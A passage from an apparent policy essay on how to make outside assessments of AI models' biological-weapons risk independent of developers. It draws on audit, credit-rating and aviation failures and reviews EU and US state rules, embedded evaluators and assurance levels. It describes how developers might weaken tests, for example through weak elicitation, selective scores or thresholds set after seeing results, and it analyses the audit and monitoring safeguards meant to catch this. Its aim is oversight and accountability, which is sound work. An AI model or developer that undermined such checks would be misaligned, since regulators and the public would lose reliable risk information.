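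Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of the gap that Oostrom found, but unpublished trials mattered a great deal. She suggests that pre-registration may be an effective remedy. Researchers publicly record a trial before it begins, so readers can learn that it exists even if the company never publishes it. Publishing more about the trials that do appear may help less, because it doesn't reveal the unpublished ones. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Sponsored trials with a publicly available protocol were no less likely to favour the sponsor than those without one.

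Cochrane's searches ended in 2015, but newer studies have reached similar conclusions. Researchers' personal finances may also matter. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* describes a study in which more than half of lead investigators had financial ties to the drug industry. Those with ties were more likely to report positive results, even after accounting for who had funded the trial. Tech Policy Press points out that some assessors in AI may come from the companies they assess and be unable to sell their shares for some time.

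The comparison with drug trials has a serious weakness, because a drug company wants its trial to find an effect, whereas a developer facing costly safeguards would prefer its biological test to find none. Results on a drug's harms are a closer parallel, but the evidence on them is poor. Cochrane had only four papers on harms, and its estimate of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could have been considerably more or less likely than others to report favourable results. The figure of 1.27 is evidence that sponsorship affects findings in general, but it is not an estimate of how far AI developers understate danger.

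### Enron, credit ratings and the 737 MAX

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it as a consultant. According to Tech Policy Press, the firm ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. A rule about who pays for an assessment would not have removed the consulting income. The same problem could arise with Scale AI, which sells developers training data as well as tests. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to those companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

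Companies that issue bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to rate them, and they can look elsewhere if they expect a poor rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to collect preliminary opinions and pay only for the most favorable. An AI developer could similarly ask several testers for early impressions and commission a report from the least critical. Requiring the developer to disclose every tester it had approached would expose this.

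The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own staff. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that this arrangement created conflicts of interest, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An official who sees only an AI developer's summary of its biological tests depends on the company in much the same way. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, so a company can fail to assess its product candidly even when it has a great deal to lose from an accident.

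### Which parts would work in biosecurity

The table sets each part of the Gujarat reform beside its nearest equivalent in AI.

| Gujarat reform | Equivalent in AI biosecurity | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | An outside body picks testers from an approved list | Developers can refuse access unless a law compels it |
| Flat fee from a central pool | A shared fund pays the testers | Developers would supply most of the money |
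| Repeat measurements | A second team reruns some of the tests on the same version of the model | Few teams are qualified |
| Bonus for accuracy | Higher pay for scores that match the rerun | A matching score doesn't show that anyone judged the danger correctly |

Of the safeguards used in other industries, repeat measurement would transfer best to AI assessment. A second team can rerun a question test much as an engineering college can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. If the team chose its own methods, it would have a good chance of finding weak elicitation in the first test. Government institutes could do this work, since they don't compete for developers' fees.

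The second team can't check how much danger a score implies. A pollution limit is a number, and researchers in a drug trial can count the patients who recover, but biological catastrophes are too rare to provide similar feedback. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 2% a year, and another at 0.2%. The probability of a decade without an attack would be 82% if the first were right and 98% if the second were, so such a decade would hardly help anyone choose between them. A bonus could therefore reward agreement with other assessors but not accuracy about the risk, and in such a small field assessors may agree because they share a mistake.

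Random assignment would still work with few testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while AI biosecurity has only a handful of comparable teams. But even with three teams, a developer that couldn't influence the draw would have no way to reward leniency with more work. The shortage would cause delays, and a developer might reasonably object to drawing a team that was also working closely with a rival.

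Access is a bigger problem. A plant in Gujarat that filed no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, yet around 30% of the plants in the experiment didn't file one in a given year. Some had closed or said the requirement didn't apply to them. AI developers have generally faced no such penalty, so a larger share of them might stay out of a voluntary scheme, including those with the most to fear from a test.

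Outsiders could also look for bias by checking whether an unusual number of results fall just below a threshold, as they did in the Gujarat data. There, the pattern had possible innocent explanations, such as plants cleaning up just enough to pass, and only the repeat measurements ruled them out. AI models' results could also cluster there innocently, because abilities that improve gradually will at some point be just short of any threshold. Several results in a row just below a threshold would therefore justify an independent retest, but would not by themselves be evidence of bias.

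### Rotation

A company that has to change assessors every few years has less time to form a comfortable relationship with any of them. Britain requires listed companies to change auditors periodically, and Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose in Tech Policy Press to extend the idea to AI. After Enron, three former heads of the US financial regulator recommended mandatory rotation to Congress, which didn't adopt it.

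Gujarat's old system required plants to change audit firms after three years in a row. False reports were still common because the plant chose the replacement, so an auditor who had to leave one client could use a reputation for leniency to win the next. Rotation therefore seems to do little unless someone other than the audited company picks the next auditor.

Changing testers often would also waste scarce expertise, because new testers need time to learn a developer's systems, and it would make results harder to compare. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields for a similar reason. For AI, an outside body could assign a team to a developer for a non-renewable term of two or three years. The team would have time to learn the developer's systems, and it would have no reason to please the developer in the hope of being reappointed.

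### A shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. That spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year per company, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as similar to the average audit fee of a large American company.

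The same percentage would now raise much more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At 0.05%, they would contribute about $360 million in total, or $90 million each on average. Fortune reported that Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, which would bring its share to $110 million. These are upper estimates, because some of the spending has nothing to do with general-purpose AI. A $360 million fund would be roughly four times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. It would have to cover every kind of AI risk, but in biology a shortage of qualified people would probably limit its work before a shortage of money did.

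Basing the charge on capital spending is a bigger problem in 2026 than the choice of percentage. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, and a rented data centre counts as its owner's capital spending. The fund would charge Amazon for buildings and chips that Anthropic uses, and might collect little from Anthropic, whose models need the assessment. Charging each developer for the computing it uses, whether owned or rented, would fix this. For Anthropic, 0.05% of the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within a year of its share sale would be about $35 million.

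Deciding who would run the fund is harder. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, should bring together the founding members and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then administer the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Both held fellowships at organisations that campaign on AI risk or rate AI companies, so their colleagues might benefit from the fund, though the case for it doesn't depend on whether they do.

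A pooled fund removes an assessor's reason to please one company, but developers would still share an interest in lenient tests. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and the plants had no say in either. If AI developers could withdraw their contributions each year, a company that supplied more than a quarter of the money, as Amazon might, could influence the fund without sitting on its board. Binding multi-year commitments would reduce that risk, as they would at the UK AI Biosecurity Lab, and so would barring contributors from helping to choose the assessors.

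Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal brewery explosion in 1865. Those entrepreneurs had a strong reason to want strict inspectors because an exploding boiler would wreck its owner's business. An AI developer would share the damage from a biological attack with everyone else, so developers who controlled a fund would have much less reason to make it strict.

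## Rules on disclosure and outside assessment

Few authorities have as much power over AI developers as Gujarat's regulator had over factories. Most American rules only require developers to publish information about their risks, though Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The European Union goes furthest. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test a model itself and fine its developer.

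The table compares seven laws and agreements. An assessor here is any outsider who tests a model or checks the developer's work.

| Rule | Biological risk | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Guaranteed access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | One of four named risks | Developer, or the Commission for its own tests | Not fixed, but the Commission pays for its own tests | "Adequate" access, which the Commission can compel for its own tests | Summaries, where they help to manage the risk |
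| California SB 53 | Yes | No assessor required | – | None | Safety policy and summaries of risk assessments |
| California SB 813 | Not singled out | Developer, from a state-approved list, if it wants one | Developer may | None | The assessor's methods and funding, but no results |
| California AB 1405 | Not singled out | Whoever commissions the audit, from a state register | Not fixed | None | Details of registered auditors |
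| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Developer | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Redacted audit report and a summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No assessor required | – | None | Safety policy and summaries of risk assessments |
| White House accord | Within a general pledge to monitor capabilities | Developer | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,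 which contains these duties.

Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It may also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer judges whether they apply. The second could matter a lot in biology, where few teams are qualified.

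The Commission's powers make up for some of this. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, more than a short launch delay would cost.

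### Disclosure in California and New York

The laws of California, New York and Illinois all treat expert-level help with making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The laws' main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law covers only general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It therefore leaves out most specialised models of proteins and genes, which researchers say are often released without basic safety assessments.

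California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. It also protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Large developers there will have to disclose what role third parties played (PolicyRisk, *S 8828*), but a developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so. The final act dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

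California added two laws about assessors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which a state agency approves "independent verification organizations". The statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them take payment from the companies they assess, but the amount can't depend on the result. The agency has until 2028 to write the criteria. A developer's one legal reason to volunteer is that a court may consider an audit that met the state's standards if someone sues over harm from the model. But as under the negligence rule, the developer would prefer an auditor who finds little.

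AB 1405 requires AI auditors who carry out certain audits to register with the state from 2029 and bars them from work where their independence is in doubt. The bill originally required auditors to wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors who hope to join a company they audit therefore still have an incentive to please it.

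### The Illinois audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety policies and reporting. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published.

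Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers still pay their own auditors, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Red Queen Bio therefore couldn't audit OpenAI, which has invested in it. But a developer also chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the following year, as factories could under Gujarat's old system.

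The auditor also doesn't have to test any model. A developer could pass by following its own policy, even if that policy relied on a weak virology test. The audit could still catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it, or published a misleading summary of a test's results, which the law also forbids.

Illinois limits one version of the marginal risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore discount information that its model repeats from a textbook, but not information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

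The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic earned $3 million about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Skipping the audit would harm a company of that size mainly by damaging its reputation.

### Protection for employees who report concerns

Several of the faults described earlier can't be detected from a published report. Only staff may know that a team reran a test until the score fell, or that executives overruled the safety group. Whistleblower protection lets them report this without losing their jobs. It also lets them give hazardous biological details to an official who has a duty to keep those details confidential, instead of to a journalist. The official still needs access to someone who can judge the biology.

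The Illinois law forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees who turn out to be wrong can still be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. California has similar protections, but MultiState reports that New York dropped its own from the final act.

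The Illinois section protects reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. This omission became a practical problem in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, an evaluator who depends on staff to explain what the documents leave out will learn less if they are afraid to talk.

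### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported that funding, access and reporting remained unsettled. Because the pledge is so general, biology could easily get little attention.

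On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

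Biology has benefited least. Anthropic created three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. This seems to conflict with the AEF-1 principle that testers control how they present their results. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Even METR can't see customer data, which would contain most evidence of attempted biological misuse. Privacy is a good reason for that limit, but the limit means nobody outside Anthropic can check its account of the five cases it disclosed in September.

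Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron created the same kind of conflict of interest.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their first assessments concern whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether safeguards work during training and internal use, so they don't directly address biological misuse. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees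 unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside check can range from a few weeks of questions to years of surveillance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to rely on a given check. The dates and costs are their rough estimates from January 2026.

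| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; testing logs, computing records and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
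| AAL-3, high | Several years; the model's inner workings and decisions as people make them | Most concealment | Several million a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Several million a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's account of how it ran its own tests. SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra probably fall at this level. An AAL-1 auditor can miss an ability that only skilled elicitation would reveal, and wouldn't know if a developer had reported the lowest of three scores.

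An AAL-2 auditor could discover misleading tests by reading the testing logs and repeating some of the company's tests. Suppose a developer ran 20 biological tests and two were misleading. An auditor who repeated five at random would have a 45% chance of picking at least one misleading test, and one who repeated ten would have a 76% chance. A developer that didn't know which tests the auditor would pick would have good reason to run all of them properly.

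AAL-2 seems feasible by December 2026, since METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have many of its features. But neither is aimed at biological weapons, and no biosecurity assessment seems to have reached that level. AAL-3 and AAL-4 remain research projects. The forecast dates depended on large investments starting soon, and AAL-3 also requires that the money come from someone other than the audited company, which would take public funding or something like the pooled fund discussed earlier. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which one side assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

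### Vouching for a redacted report

Even a thorough audit helps the public only if people can trust what the company releases. Suppose an auditor reports that a model's safeguards held in nine tests and failed in a tenth, and the developer removes the tenth result from the public version because it could guide an attacker. The removal may be justified, but a report of nine successes would mislead readers.

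The auditor, who has seen both the full report and the public version, can first check whether the stated reason for each removal is genuine. The auditor then judges whether readers of only the public version would reach the same overall conclusion as readers of the full report. If so, the auditor signs a statement that the public version is fair. If not, the auditor can warn that the missing material would make readers more worried, without describing the failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a statement for public summaries, with arbitration when the two sides disagree.

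This works only for evidence the auditor received. If the developer never handed over the tenth result, the auditor could sign in good faith and still mislead the public. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

In Illinois, the developer redacts the audit report, has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, and sends the state the redacted version. The lead auditor signs the original report, but nobody independent has to confirm that the public version is fair. Having the auditor sign the redacted version too would fix this with almost no extra work. METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions provides a similar check, but readers have to interpret METR's silence as agreement.

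### Which remedy protects which step

No single remedy protects the whole assessment. The table matches each step to the remedies that would help most.

| Step | What could go wrong | Remedy | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | The developer avoids tests that might look bad | Outsiders choose some of the tests | SecureBio does this by agreement; the EU code requires outside tests, with exceptions |
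| Elicitation | Testers don't try hard enough | A second team repeats tests without safeguards and inspects the logs | Short outside tests exist, but usually without the logs |
| Threshold | Staff set it after seeing the score | The developer gives a dated threshold to an outsider before testing | State laws require published thresholds, but not precise ones |
| Release decision | Leaders overrule a warning | Outside experts record their verdict first; staff can report safely | Some whistleblower protection; the Commission can restrict a model |
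| Publication | The developer leaves out bad results | The auditor vouches for redactions or publishes separately | METR at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI |

American law helps most with publication and least with elicitation, even though problems with elicitation did the most damage in the earlier worked example. A transparency report can accurately summarise a test that was too weak to find anything. The Illinois audit may also come months after a launch, so it can discourage a bad release decision but usually can't prevent one.

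Preventing staff from moving a threshold would take little effort. A developer could send its threshold and its planned number of test runs to a government institute in a sealed file, which the institute could open when the system card was published. The developer would not have to make anything hazardous public.

### Objections

For the largest companies, cost is a weak objection to an audit. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, it would equal 0.2% of annual revenue, which is noticeable but affordable.

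Delay can cost far more. By the earlier estimate, a two-week wait could cost Anthropic about $250 million in revenue. Developers can avoid most of this cost if outside assessors start testing early versions, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, or already work inside the company. The launch may still have to wait if the assessors find something serious, but a developer can't object to that delay without rejecting the purpose of the test.

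A more serious worry is that audits will become a formality. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so auditors often have to check a company against its own promises. Illinois also fines developers that break their own policies, giving them a reason to promise less. Governments could respond by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and letting auditors work out how to test for it. That would be hard in biology, where experts disagree about what a score means, but a minimum standard for elicitation should be easier to agree on.

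Developers also fear leaks, with some reason, because a stolen model could help attackers and METR works with several competing developers. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on company premises and limit the notes auditors take. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. Technical protection is less mature. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the tester and the tests from the developer, but only on small models that no customer uses.

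The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right if the aim is to check everything, but a small team can still check a random sample, as in the example of the 20 tests, provided the company doesn't choose it. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as part-time auditors, which could help in biology because universities already employ most of the relevant specialists. But more auditors won't help much if the tests are poor. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

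Government testers avoid many of these commercial pressures but face political ones. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That task gives its testers a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use. An administration in a dispute with a company might also welcome a bad result for that company's model. Brundage and colleagues propose that any body overseeing auditors should have several sources of funding and a board appointed by more than one government. For a single model, a simpler protection is to have the same tests run by a private team that has the right to publish its results, because a government result that politicians had altered would then disagree with the private team's.
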